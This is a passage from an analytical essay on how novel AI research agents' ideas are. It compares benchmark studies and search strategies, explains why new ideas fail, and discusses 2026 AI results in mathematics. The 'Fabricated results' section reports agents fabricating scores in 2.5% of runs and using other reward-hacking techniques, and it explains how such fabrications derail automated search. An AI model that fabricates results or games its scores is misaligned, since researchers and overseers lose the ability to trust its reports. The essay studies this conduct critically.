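$$\text{Impact}(e)=\frac{S(e)-S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{top}}-S_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

If the placeholder scores 0.60 and the competition's winner 0.90, an attempt that scores 0.84 has an impact of 0.8.

To measure H-creativity, a program used embeddings to find the most similar human solutions, and GPT-5 then graded the difference from 0 to 4. P-creativity is also scored from 0 to 4. A 0 is routine, a 1 recombines existing parts, a 2 adds something new within the usual framework, a 3 does both, and a 4 reframes the whole problem.

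These are the average H-creativity grades:

| Solutions | H-creativity | Runs that reached medal level |
|---|---|---|
| Human, gold medal | 0.74 | – |
| Human, silver medal | 0.52 | – |
| Human, bronze medal | 0.29 | – |
| GPT-5 | 1.42 | 21.25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 | 10.85% |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 | – |

The last row is a check on the novelty measure. Bhushan and colleagues took agents' solutions to one competition and graded them as if they were entries to another with a different type of data. They argue that GPT-5's novelty was purposeful because its solutions got much lower novelty grades than these irrelevant ones. That seems right, but the check also shows that a solution to the wrong problem can get the highest novelty grade in the table.

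The human solutions had a disadvantage on novelty. People wrote the medal-winning notebooks after the competitions had ended, when they could study everyone else's public work. Someone who improves on the best public solution will usually end up with something similar to it. An agent working without those solutions will more often produce a method that differs from them, even if it is no more inventive.

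The judge may also have favoured AI solutions. Bhushan and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 was biased towards its own work by comparing its P-creativity grades with those given by DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5 graded its own solutions less generously than Qwen's. But the test included no human solutions, so it can't rule out a preference for AI work in general.

Comparing the agents' performance with that of medal winners is unfair to the agents, because every medal winner reached medal level by definition. Kaggle gives medals to roughly the top tenth of teams in a large competition, so reaching medal level in 21.25% of runs is respectable. A better comparison would use ordinary competitors, who probably produced many unusual solutions that scored badly.

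Comparing attempts within the agents' own runs gives more useful evidence. If new ideas helped, attempts that became more novel should also have tended to improve the score. The correlation between the change in P-creativity and the change in impact was practically zero: −0.02 for GPT-5, 0.06 for Qwen in AIDE, and −0.03 for Qwen in another harness, AIRA-Dojo.

Bhushan and colleagues also examined 92 attempts that ranked in both the most novel fifth and the worst-performing fifth. In 87% of cases, the agent tried to refine the idea instead of abandoning it, but the median change in impact was zero. In one run on classifying cassava leaf diseases, GPT-5 reached the maximum H-creativity grade of 4 early on and then got the same accuracy six times in a row.

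### Steering the search towards new ideas

Agents might produce few good new ideas because of how they search. An agent that always builds on its best result has little reason to try anything unusual. In *Heuresis*, Antoniades, Nathani and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing six search strategies in three areas of machine learning: training language models from scratch, reinforcement learning from an agent's own latest behaviour, and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model).

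The strategies take their names from established methods, which usually work like this:

- Greedy search always builds on the idea with the best score so far.
- MAP-Elites divides the possible solutions into a grid, for example by model size and type of change. It modifies an existing solution, works out which cell the new version belongs in, and keeps it if it beats the solution already there. As *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2025) explains, the result is a collection of the best solutions from every part of the grid.
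- Go-Explore keeps an archive of promising earlier points. It returns to one of them, often one that it has rarely visited, and explores from there.
- Islands runs several groups of solutions separately and occasionally moves good ones between groups. This stops an early leader from taking over the whole search.
- Curiosity rewards surprising results, so the search moves towards areas it can't yet predict well.
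- Omni uses a model of what people find interesting to choose what to try next, an approach that *OMNI* (2023) introduced.

Suppose the best recipe for an optimizer needs 3,000 steps and a completely different one needs 3,200. Greedy search ignores the second recipe, but MAP-Elites keeps it if it is the best in its cell, and can go on improving it.

Antoniades and colleagues scored 3,222 runs on quality, diversity and novelty. The novelty scale compares each idea with earlier work. No idea received the top rating, "Original", and only a few received "Minor Similarity". If one idea in 1,000 were original, the chance of finding none in a sample of this size would be only about 4%. That calculation treats the ideas as independent, but ideas from the same search often build on each other.

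Part of the result might also come from how the runs were rated. The study has too many runs for experts to have rated them all, so a model probably assigned the ratings. Schopf and Färber's benchmark showed that model judges tend to avoid extreme grades, and "Original" is an extreme grade.

Antoniades and colleagues could use different strategies to steer the search towards quality, diversity or novelty, but no strategy expanded what they call the quality-novelty frontier. An idea is on this frontier if no other idea is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Suppose one idea scores 90 for quality and 1 for novelty, and another scores 80 and 3. A strategy that produces more ideas like the second moves the search along the frontier. To expand the frontier, a strategy would have to produce an idea that scores, say, 90 and 3.

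Only one of the more novel ideas, those with little similarity to earlier work, reached the top ten by quality. Whether this is a poor result depends on how many such ideas there were. If each area had about 1,074 runs and its own top ten, an average idea would have slightly less than a 1% chance of getting in. With 100 of the more novel ideas, chance alone would put about one in a top ten. With 30, the expected number would be 0.3, and one would be a fairly good result.

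Antoniades and colleagues also report that novel ideas never came close to the best scores from known recipes. Again, we should expect some gap when there are few novel ideas, since the best of 30 attempts is usually worse than the best of 3,000. The results clearly show that good new ideas were rare, but they are weaker evidence that a typical new idea was worse than a typical old one.

Other studies also suggest that the search strategy matters less than it might seem. Bhushan and colleagues compared greedy, tree-based and evolutionary search on three of their tasks, and all three soon reached similar levels of P-creativity and impact. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested greedy search against strategies such as UCB1, which also gives some preference to solutions the agent has rarely built on. It concluded that an agent with good records of its earlier solutions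 can already weigh different approaches and adapt its own search.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple greedy agent matched a tree-search agent overall, and that both did much better than four other agents. But greedy search tended to do better when there were many ways to improve, and broader strategies when there were few. Original ideas that work are presumably rare, so broader strategies should have had their best chance in *Heuresis*, but they still produced nothing that counted as original.

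### Fabricated results

Antoniades and colleagues confirmed 40 fabrications in 1,628 scored runs, or 2.5%, and saw agents use various other reward-hacking techniques. The fabrication rate is close to the 2% of runs that could explain the exploits in AutoResearchEval, though the two studies counted different things.

A few fabricated results can do a lot of damage in an automated search. Under greedy search, a fabricated record score becomes the starting point for every later idea until a genuine result beats it, which may never happen. MAP-Elites would limit the damage at first because the fabricated result would occupy only one cell of the grid, but ideas derived from it could spread to other cells. Antoniades and colleagues therefore had to detect fabrications to keep the search on the actual task.

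A stricter harness may prevent some of this, since Prime Intellect's audits in August found no cheating.

### How the definition changes the rate

The three studies seem to disagree about how novel agents' work is, but they used different reference sets and thresholds:

| Study | Reference set | Threshold | Solutions counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The task's standard technique and the judge's knowledge | Core idea clearly outside the standard methods | Best of three runs | 3 of 252 novel |
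| Bhushan and colleagues | Public solutions to the same competition | None; grades from 0 to 4 | Every valid attempt | Average of 1.42 for GPT-5 |
| Antoniades and colleagues | Earlier work | "Original" | Every scored run | 0 of 3,222 original |

Whether Kimi's video solution counts as novel depends on what it is compared with. It was novel compared with the standard methods for its task, and it would probably also have received a high H-creativity grade in a Kaggle competition where nobody had published a motion-based solution. But it could hardly count as original compared with all earlier work, including video compression.

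The effect of the threshold is just as large. GPT-5's average grade of 1.42 doesn't show what share of its solutions were novel, because many different sets of grades have the same average. Suppose 1,000 attempts received these invented grades:

| Grade | Attempts | Share with this grade or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% |
| 1 | 350 | 80% |
| 2 | 300 | 45% |
| 3 | 130 | 15% |
| 4 | 20 | 2% |

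The average is 1.42. If any recombination counts as new, the agent's solutions are new 80% of the time. If a solution has to reframe the problem, the figure is 2%, close to the 1.2% in AutoResearchEval. The studies' findings may therefore be more consistent than their headline results suggest.

*Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) uses an even looser definition. It measures historical novelty as the share of ideas that depart from existing knowledge. An idea counts as a departure unless the model's reasoning explicitly ties it to a specific setting or finding from an outside source and the change stays within what that source supports. Raising the learning rate by 30% without mentioning a source therefore counts as a departure, though it would be ordinary tuning in AutoResearchEval. This definition also penalises a model for citing its sources, since an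 agent that copied a paper without mentioning it would look more original than one that cited it.

### Newer models and the missing human rate

Newer models have since overtaken all the ones that produced these results. Bhushan and colleagues used two models from 2025, and Li and colleagues finished their runs on 10 July 2026 with models from the first half of that year. *Heuresis* dates from June 2026, so its agents can't be newer than that. Stronger models found no fundamentally new method in Prime Intellect's August study either, though the study didn't require one.

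A more serious gap is that nobody has measured how often people would produce novel solutions under the same rules. Without that comparison, the 1.2% rate is hard to interpret, because many of the AutoResearchEval tasks have a good textbook solution, and a human engineer with 12 hours would be sensible to use it. If experts also produced a novel approach 1% of the time, the low rate would be due more to the tasks than to the agents.

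The NanoGPT speedrun is weak evidence that the human rate can be much higher. METR counted about a quarter of the speedrun's 77 records as inventions, but it used a looser definition of invention, and its count excludes failed ideas.

AutoResearchEval already has an expert's solution for each of its 36 tasks, and classifying these in the same way would take little effort, but 36 solutions are too few to compare the experts' rate with the agents'. If experts produced novel approaches at the agents' rate of 1.2%, a set of 36 solutions would contain none about 65% of the time. At a rate of 5%, it would still contain none about 16% of the time. A fair comparison would need a few hundred human solutions, with the same time limits and the same choice of the best of three attempts. With 252 solutions, a human rate of 5% would produce about 13 novel approaches, compared with the agents' three.

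## Why new proposals fail more often than incremental ones

Agents' new ideas rarely beat known methods, but that doesn't prove the ideas are bad. New ideas may usually fail no matter who proposes them. Agents may also test good ideas too briefly, use a search method that discards them, or never think of them. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and each calls for a different remedy.

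### Most new ideas fail for people too

METR estimated in July 2026 that a 1% speedup costs people about $2,500, or roughly 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. The estimate is based partly on interviews with two contributors who had together set about 25 of the speedrun's records. They had spent around 140 hours on six records that improved the time by 9.8% in total, and most of those hours went into ideas that failed. One of them tried about 30 ideas over three days at Christmas, and only Paired Head Attention worked.

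That is a success rate of about 3%, and the usual rate is probably lower, because METR asked about work that had led to a record. If each of the 38 ideas that Claude Code wrote up on 3 May had a 1 in 30 chance of working, the chance that all 38 would fail would be (29/30)³⁸, or 28%. A day without a success is therefore weak evidence that the agent's ideas were worse than a person's.

METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from its code. By these estimates, a 1% speedup took about two hours with an imported idea and roughly eight times as long with an invented one. This ratio is doubtful, because METR's prompt told the model that inventions require more exploration. The two-hour figure also excludes the work of the researchers who developed the imported method.

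Still, an agent that wants a record has a good reason to start with small changes. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Small tweak | New mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 20% | 2% |
| Steps saved if it works | 10 | 150 |
| Runs needed for a fair test | 1 | 10 |
| Expected steps saved per run | 2 | 0.3 |

With these numbers, Claude Code's 81 runs in the novelty wave would have been enough to test eight new mechanisms fairly, with a 15% chance that at least one worked. The 605 runs it made in v1 would have covered 60 mechanisms and raised the chance to 70%.

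Tweaks become less valuable as the agent uses up the good ones. Once their success rate falls to 3%, a tweak saves 0.3 steps per run on average, the same as a new mechanism. The new mechanism may then be the better choice, because one that works brings new settings to tune, a benefit the table doesn't include.

The agents METR tested didn't make that switch. METR measured them by their expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is the cheaper choice, and above it the person is. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, which gave horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. (These figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. At $1,000 per 1% speedup, they fall to $120 and $160.)

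Both agents found some easy improvements and then mostly stalled. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely by changing a few settings, and Opus 4.8 kept testing dozens of settings after its last successful change. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The low success rate of new ideas explains why an agent would start with tuning, but not why it would continue after tuning stopped working.

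### The old method has had more tuning

Giving a new method and an old one the same number of further runs favours the old one, because people or agents have usually spent hundreds of runs tuning it already. In Prime Intellect's spring experiment, the agents added to the new methods' disadvantage by not retuning basic settings such as the learning rate.

A contributor METR interviewed had a similar problem with a published method. It gave no benefit at first, and the contributor spent two days on it, almost entirely on tuning. They then found by chance that a small change to the learning rate made the method give a 0.3% speedup. An agent that allowed two runs per idea would probably have rejected the method.

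Seed noise makes a first small gain even harder to see. Suppose a new optimizer would lower the loss by 0.001 if someone tuned it properly, but running it with the old optimizer's settings raises the loss by 0.002. In its first runs, it will be 0.001 worse on average. Single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so the difference between one run of each optimizer has a standard deviation of

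$$0.0013\times\sqrt{2}\approx 0.0018.$$

The new optimizer will look better in only about 29% of these comparisons. Even after the agent finds the right settings, the new optimizer will look worse in 29% of them. For the true improvement of 0.001 to equal two standard errors, the agent would need about 14 runs of each optimizer, or at least seven hours of training.

The old method's score may also be partly luck. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) describes a team of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents that spent 104 hours turning a raw language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, into a general assistant. The agents re-evaluated 23 of their best models, and 19 had scored higher in the first evaluation than their later average. The typical difference was only 0.4 points, but a new idea has to make up that difference if the agent compares it with the old method's first score.

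The same team also developed a new approach much less than the old one. After 36 hours, one agent noticed that all of the team's models had learned mainly from the same data, so it trained another on different data. This model scored about 55, compared with 62 for the team's best, and the agent dropped it after one round of experiments. But the best model had gone through a day and a half of training, repairs and merging, so the comparison doesn't show which data was better. None of the agents compared two data sources under otherwise equal conditions.

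Settings that suit one method can also harm another. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) moved their agent from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, to CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, had lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 on CIFAR-100. The agent kept its old settings and retested them only after a person told it to. Replacing an optimizer could similarly change which settings work best.

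Many of Claude Code's new mechanisms seemed to do nothing, though, and more tuning can't make such a mechanism useful. Extra runs also help only if the agent uses them well, and most agents in MLS-Bench didn't.

### Loops that discard temporary losses

Karpathy's autoresearch is a greedy search, so it can't find an improvement that requires the result to get worse first. For example, if training with a new optimizer takes 30 more steps before the agent retunes the learning rate but 40 fewer afterwards, the loop will discard the optimizer after the first run.

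Safdar and Saadeldin's case study shows how this can happen over a long project. For ten weeks, one agent worked on an image classifier whose attention mechanism, unusually, could compare channels (different features of the image) but not positions. The agent tested about 100 changes one at a time and kept a change only if it beat the current best design.

The agent soon used up the easy gains. Nine of its first 13 changes succeeded, and the first change alone accounted for about 80% of the total improvement on CIFAR-10. Only six of the next 29 succeeded, adding an average of 0.17 points each. Nearly all of the changes up to that point had been to settings.

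Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to research papers, let it edit the code more freely, and told it to ground its proposals in earlier work. Code changes rose from 5% of its proposals to 76%. The success rate rose only from 36% to 38%, so the more ambitious proposals didn't fail more often. It isn't clear which of the three modifications led the agent to propose more code changes.

In the last phase, the agent had to propose bold structural ideas and check the novelty of each one. Only two of its 18 proposals (11%) succeeded, compared with 32% in the phase before. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the novelty requirement, because the agent moved to ImageNet, a much larger dataset, at the same time. By then the design had also been through about 100 rounds of selection, which left less to gain.

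The agent also became more cautious after failures. When a bold idea failed, it went back to small changes for several experiments, even though its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It tried one only after a person prompted it. Late in the project, its best design used a published way of simplifying attention. The agent made five small modifications to it, all of which failed. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it needed a completely different approach, but it usually proposed another modification next.

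Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the agent's preference for small steps mainly to the keep-or-discard rule, and its caution after failures to the model. They ran one agent once and never tried a different rule, so both explanations are tentative.

Other researchers have tried different rules, with modest success. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing ideas from improving code. The system groups ideas into broad directions, ranks the directions and the ideas, and sends some agents to directions with little evidence so far. Averaged over three runs of each task, it beat the best competing system by 1.6 points on five software optimization tasks and by 4.9 points on longer tasks in model development and GPU programming.

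Choi and colleagues also prove that exploring widely is more valuable when many directions look plausible but only a few are good. If only one of 20 directions is good, an agent that tries three at random has a 15% chance of finding it, and trying 12 raises that to 60%. If ten are good, trying three already gives an 89% chance of finding at least one.

Novel optimizers probably belong to the first case, so greedy search should be especially bad at finding them. But Choi and colleagues measured performance, not novelty, and in *Heuresis* even strategies designed for diversity produced no original ideas. A better loop can stop an agent from discarding good ideas, but the agent still has to produce them.

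### Models return to the same ideas

All four agents in Athanor chose the same public dataset within the first hour, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture. The agents looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets and used 27. They were copies of one model with the same instructions, so using four of them added less variety than four different researchers would have.

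A set of proposals is less likely to contain one that works if many of them repeat the same idea. If each distinct idea has a 1 in 30 chance of working, a set of 38 distinct ideas has a 72% chance of containing at least one that works. If the 38 are really ten ideas in different words, the chance is 29%.

Agents can also get stuck on the idea they start with. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas et al., 2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming task. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps persisted even with much more computation. The team then mapped the submissions by how similar a language model judged their approaches to be. Most individual runs stayed in one small region of the map, which the team calls an "idea basin", and the eight runs ended up in five basins.

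Their remedy has two parts. Twice during a run, the system copies the agent's files to four new agents (the fork) and starts each one with an empty chat history (the flush). The new agents work separately for a short time, and the system continues with the best one. These are the average scores on 11 tasks, on a scale that runs from the worst result to the best:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
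| One uninterrupted run | 0.45 |
| Flush only | 0.55 |
| Fork only | 0.57 |
| Fork and flush | 0.71 |

Flushing leaves the model and its files unchanged, so part of the narrowness must come from the agent rereading its earlier reasoning. The two parts together gained 0.26, slightly more than the 0.22 they gained separately. Taking a fresh look at existing work is evidently more effective than starting over several times. On the full set of 13 tasks, the method scored 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the best of four shorter, independent runs at the same total cost and 0.47 for a single run.

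The papers an agent reads can also narrow its ideas. For *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used ten models to generate 45,000 research ideas, some from a topic alone and others from a topic and a set of eight papers. Ideas from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated without papers. But when the team pooled ideas from different sets, four of the five ways of choosing papers increased variety by 10.2% to 18.1%.

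To see which papers mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's predictions for the text of an idea. They did this separately for each idea's motivation, core idea, approach and testing plan. In 79.3% of cases, only one or two papers were the most influential across all four parts. Organisers could therefore get more variety by giving each agent different papers. This might not work as well with newer models, since the 2026 models produced slightly more varied ideas without papers than with them. Even when ideas were more varied, their average novelty scores barely changed.

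The best counterargument is that concentrating on a few ideas is often sensible. Athanor's agents used only known methods, and their final model scored slightly higher than the developer's own assistant, which was built from a model of the same size. The scores were 67.3 and 66.5 on the tasks the agents could see, and 48.2 and 47.9 on tasks they couldn't. People concentrate too, since most human entries on the optimizer track are also modifications of Muon. AI systems have also solved open problems in mathematics, so models aren't always confined to obvious ideas.

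### Agents commit too early

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers. One was about the structure of a language model's personas, and the other about detecting when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

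Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the harness. But between those two stages, they had trouble deciding whether an idea was worth pursuing.

The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses and tested them on small or artificial datasets. When these tests failed, they moved to something less ambitious. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days arguing that no such method could work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

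Weak tests do the most damage when an agent tries its most ambitious ideas first and falls back on safer ones. If a small experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops each idea after one failure will reject 70% of its good ideas. It will then end up with a safe idea even if the bold one was right.

A second attempt at the tables project, using GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, had a similar outcome. That agent used up its model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. But the evidence covers only two projects, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disagree among themselves about whether the problem was a lack of creativity or poor reasoning.

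Earlier studies give conflicting evidence on whether ideas or execution are the bigger weakness. In ResearchGym, GPT-5 still failed when it was told the winning method, which points to execution. Si and colleagues' 2025 study points to the ideas. It had 43 researchers, rather than agents, carry out ideas from people and from a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on one idea, and other experts reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from. After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality.

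Agents' mistakes can't explain that result, because people carried out both kinds of idea. The AI ideas were probably worse than they looked on paper. But they came from a 2024 model, so the study is weak evidence of how good a current model's ideas are.

### Evidence that agents search well

The results in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) are more favourable to agents. Li analysed 10,469 experiments in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed systems to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the differences in performance, and the other settings explained 6%. On a second dataset, architecture explained 75%. Li concludes that the agents were searching for better designs and not merely tuning hyperparameters.

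But the agents chose from a fixed set of six existing video or image models, five ways to process a sequence of frames, and four ways to summarise the result. That allows 120 architectures, all combinations of known parts. Choosing well among them is useful but doesn't produce a new mechanism.

The 94% also measures how much the options differed, not how the agents spent their time or where their improvements came from. One of the available models never scored above 0.556, while the best reached 0.9245. Including a few very bad options makes the choice of option look more important, even if an agent spends nearly all its time tuning the best one.

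Li also found that the agents scored 0.985 after 50 experiments, compared with 0.965 for random choices from the same menu. The comparison favours the agents because Li counted only experiments run after fixing several bugs. By then the agents had completed about 7,500 others and had presumably learned from them, while the random search started with no earlier results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It tests how well a model chooses and interprets experiments. The model describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent writes all the code and runs it, and the model decides what to try next. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, and each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one GPU. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent.

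The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 GPU hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that agents generally have poor judgement about experiments. Kirgis and colleagues' agents used the older Opus 4.8, so newer models may also be less likely to commit too early.

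Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem and chose tasks with quick, clear feedback. They scored how efficiently a model reached good results, not the novelty of its approach, so a model can do well by quickly identifying which known method will work. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

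Together with Kirgis and colleagues' results, this suggests that agents' judgement depends on the feedback they get. An agent can learn a lot from a score that arrives within the hour. But a new mechanism often scores poorly until someone has worked on it for days, and until then the agent has to decide with little evidence whether to continue.

### An experiment to separate the causes

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) usefully addresses part of the problem by comparing four conditions across 3,106 training runs: an agent that can change anything, an agent that can only tune settings, a random search over architectures, and a fixed default. It attributes the gain from the default to the best tuned version to tuning, and any further gain to architecture. This slightly overstates architecture's contribution, because the unrestricted agent can also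 tune each new design.

A test of novelty could combine this with TasteVal's fixed coding agent. Organisers would collect new optimizer ideas from agents and from experienced speedrun contributors, and apply the same novelty check to both. One coding agent would implement all the ideas without knowing who had proposed which. Each idea would get 50 runs, and the organisers would record its performance after the first two. They would also let the agents test some of their own ideas, with and without a rule that keeps several losing ideas in development.

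| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| People's and agents' ideas fail equally often, even after 50 runs | Most new ideas fail for anyone |
| Many ideas lose after two runs but win after 50 | The old method has an advantage in tuning |
| Agents do better when they keep losing ideas in development | The usual loop discards ideas too soon |
| People's ideas succeed more often with the same coding agent | Agents' ideas are weaker or too similar |
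| Agents' ideas succeed with the fixed coding agent but fail when the agents test them | Agents commit too early or execute badly |

To tell whether agents' ideas were weaker or just too similar, the organisers could group duplicates and compare the success rate per distinct idea.

The full experiment would take many runs because successes are rare. Reliably distinguishing a 3% success rate from a 10% rate would take about 200 ideas from each source. At 50 runs per idea, that is 20,000 runs, about twice as many as in Prime Intellect's whole spring experiment. Comparing final losses instead of counting successes would take fewer runs, since even a failed idea would provide some information.

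A smaller first step would be to give each of the 38 ideas from 3 May 50 runs. That would take 1,900 runs, fewer than Codex used in v1, and would show whether any of the ideas had failed only for lack of tuning.

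## Open problems as a test of novelty

An unsolved problem in mathematics requires novelty because there is no published solution for an agent to copy or tune. Success is also easier to define than in an optimizer experiment, since a proof is either valid or not. Many of the AI proofs of 2026 are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A valid proof guarantees that the result is new, provided nobody has already solved the problem in an obscure paper, but it doesn't guarantee that the method is new. An agent could borrow a technique from a neighbouring field or carry out the last step of a strategy that other people devised. InnoGym's formula does not distinguish between new and old methods in these cases, because it gives infinite novelty to any valid solution of a problem with no known solutions.

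### Beating n log n

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results by one of its models. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists faster ways to compute the Fourier transform and to multiply whole numbers among these results.

The Fourier transform turns a list of *n* samples, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies in it. Since 1965, the standard method has been the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about *n* log *n* operations. Computers can also use the FFT to multiply very large numbers. The method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers. The faster FFT method transforms both lists of digits, multiplies the results position by position, reverses the transform and does the carrying.

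In 2021, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven got multiplication down to *n* log *n* steps, which most experts believed was the limit. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, gives the new bound as

$$n\,(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 2^{-182}.$$

The gain is far too small to matter in practice. For a number with 10⁸⁰ bits, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, (log *n*)^ε differs from 1 by less than one part in 10⁵⁴. Harvey still considers the improvement enormous. All the progress between 1971 and 2021 removed a factor of log log *n*, and (log *n*)^ε eventually becomes much larger than log log *n*, however small ε is.

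Much of the algorithm is old. It builds directly on the 2021 method, in which Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, reduced multiplication to a collection of Fourier transforms. It also uses two well-known ways of breaking up a transform, Rader's algorithm and Bluestein's. The new part, as vitalik.eth (2026), in *What AI math is like*, explains it, is a trick for doing many small steps together:

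1. The algorithm arranges the data in many dimensions and lines up the steps that mix two numbers, so that they happen in *k* dimensions at once. This turns them into Walsh transforms.
2. A Walsh transform takes 2ᵏ numbers, one at each corner of a *k*-dimensional cube, and mixes neighbouring corners along one dimension at a time. It therefore needs *k* rounds.
3. The algorithm runs a large batch of these transforms and makes cubes trade places partway through, using additions and subtractions. If two cubes trade places, each place in memory needs only *k* − 1 rounds.

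With just two cubes, the trick gains nothing. Cubes can be combined only after they have gone through the same rounds of mixing, and aligning the two takes the two rounds that the trade saved. With many dimensions and a very large batch, the algorithm has a slight advantage.

This looks like a new mechanism made from simple parts. It also contradicted what the field expected, so it is hard to explain as the model repeating what experts already thought. Harvey says that most of the other results in the release "were at least supposed to be true".

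On 24 November, OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform in linear circuits, the standard theoretical model, which counts only weighted sums of two earlier values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that about *n*√(log *n*) operations are sufficient and necessary, up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. For a million samples, this reduces the multiplier of *n* from about 20 to about 4.5, ignoring constant factors.

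The faster circuit again processes many Walsh transforms together. With suitably shifted signs, a low-degree polynomial gives nearly every output exactly. The positions where it fails are known in advance, so the circuit can correct them separately.

OpenAI's proof that no circuit can do better needed a different idea, a measure that combines a matrix's rank (the number of independent rows) with its number of nonzero entries. This measure separates the Fourier matrix from a matrix that only shuffles its inputs. Rank alone cannot, because both matrices have full rank, even though the shuffle takes no arithmetic. Earlier proofs of a lower bound needed extra restrictions, such as Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 assumption that no constant in the circuit is larger than 1.

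### Refining a method and replacing it

Matrix multiplication offers a direct comparison between small refinements and a new approach. The usual measure is the exponent ω: multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly *n*^ω operations. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, list the best known values up to August, and vitalik.eth gives OpenAI's:

| Date | Best known exponent |
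|---|---|
| 1990 | 2.376 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 (Google DeepMind's AI-based optimizer) | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 (OpenAI) | 2.25 |

OpenAI's improvement was about 25 times the total progress of the previous 36 years. A big jump doesn't prove that an idea is new, but refinement had nearly stopped producing gains by then. Maier also says the result comes from the same theory of prices as the Fourier lower bound.

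The best expert testimony about a new method concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career on the conjecture, read OpenAI's proof the day it came out. In messages that Aaronson published, she complained about its confusing writing and irrelevant citations but said it invents a completely new code (a way of encoding information with redundancy), which she described as "not the long code, not the short code – some alien craziness."

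That is a first impression, but it comes from someone who knew the existing methods very well. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found the opposite when proposals with new terminology turned out to reuse existing methods.

Checking novelty can take much longer than checking correctness. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A computer can check every line, but somebody has to extract the main ideas before anyone can compare those ideas with earlier work.

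### Whose method solved Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. In September, OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *No. 025* (Torres, 2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked in parallel for 88 hours to produce the proof.

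The public novelty check started even before the announcement. A few hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had published a statement about where the method came from. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", summarises his account, which has three stages:

- Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the basic strategy and used it to produce blowup with rough outside forces.
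- Buckmaster and Alpöge, with a lot of help from Claude and Codex, extended it to smooth forces for several related equations. These included the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.
- OpenAI then used its agents to attack the Navier–Stokes equations themselves.

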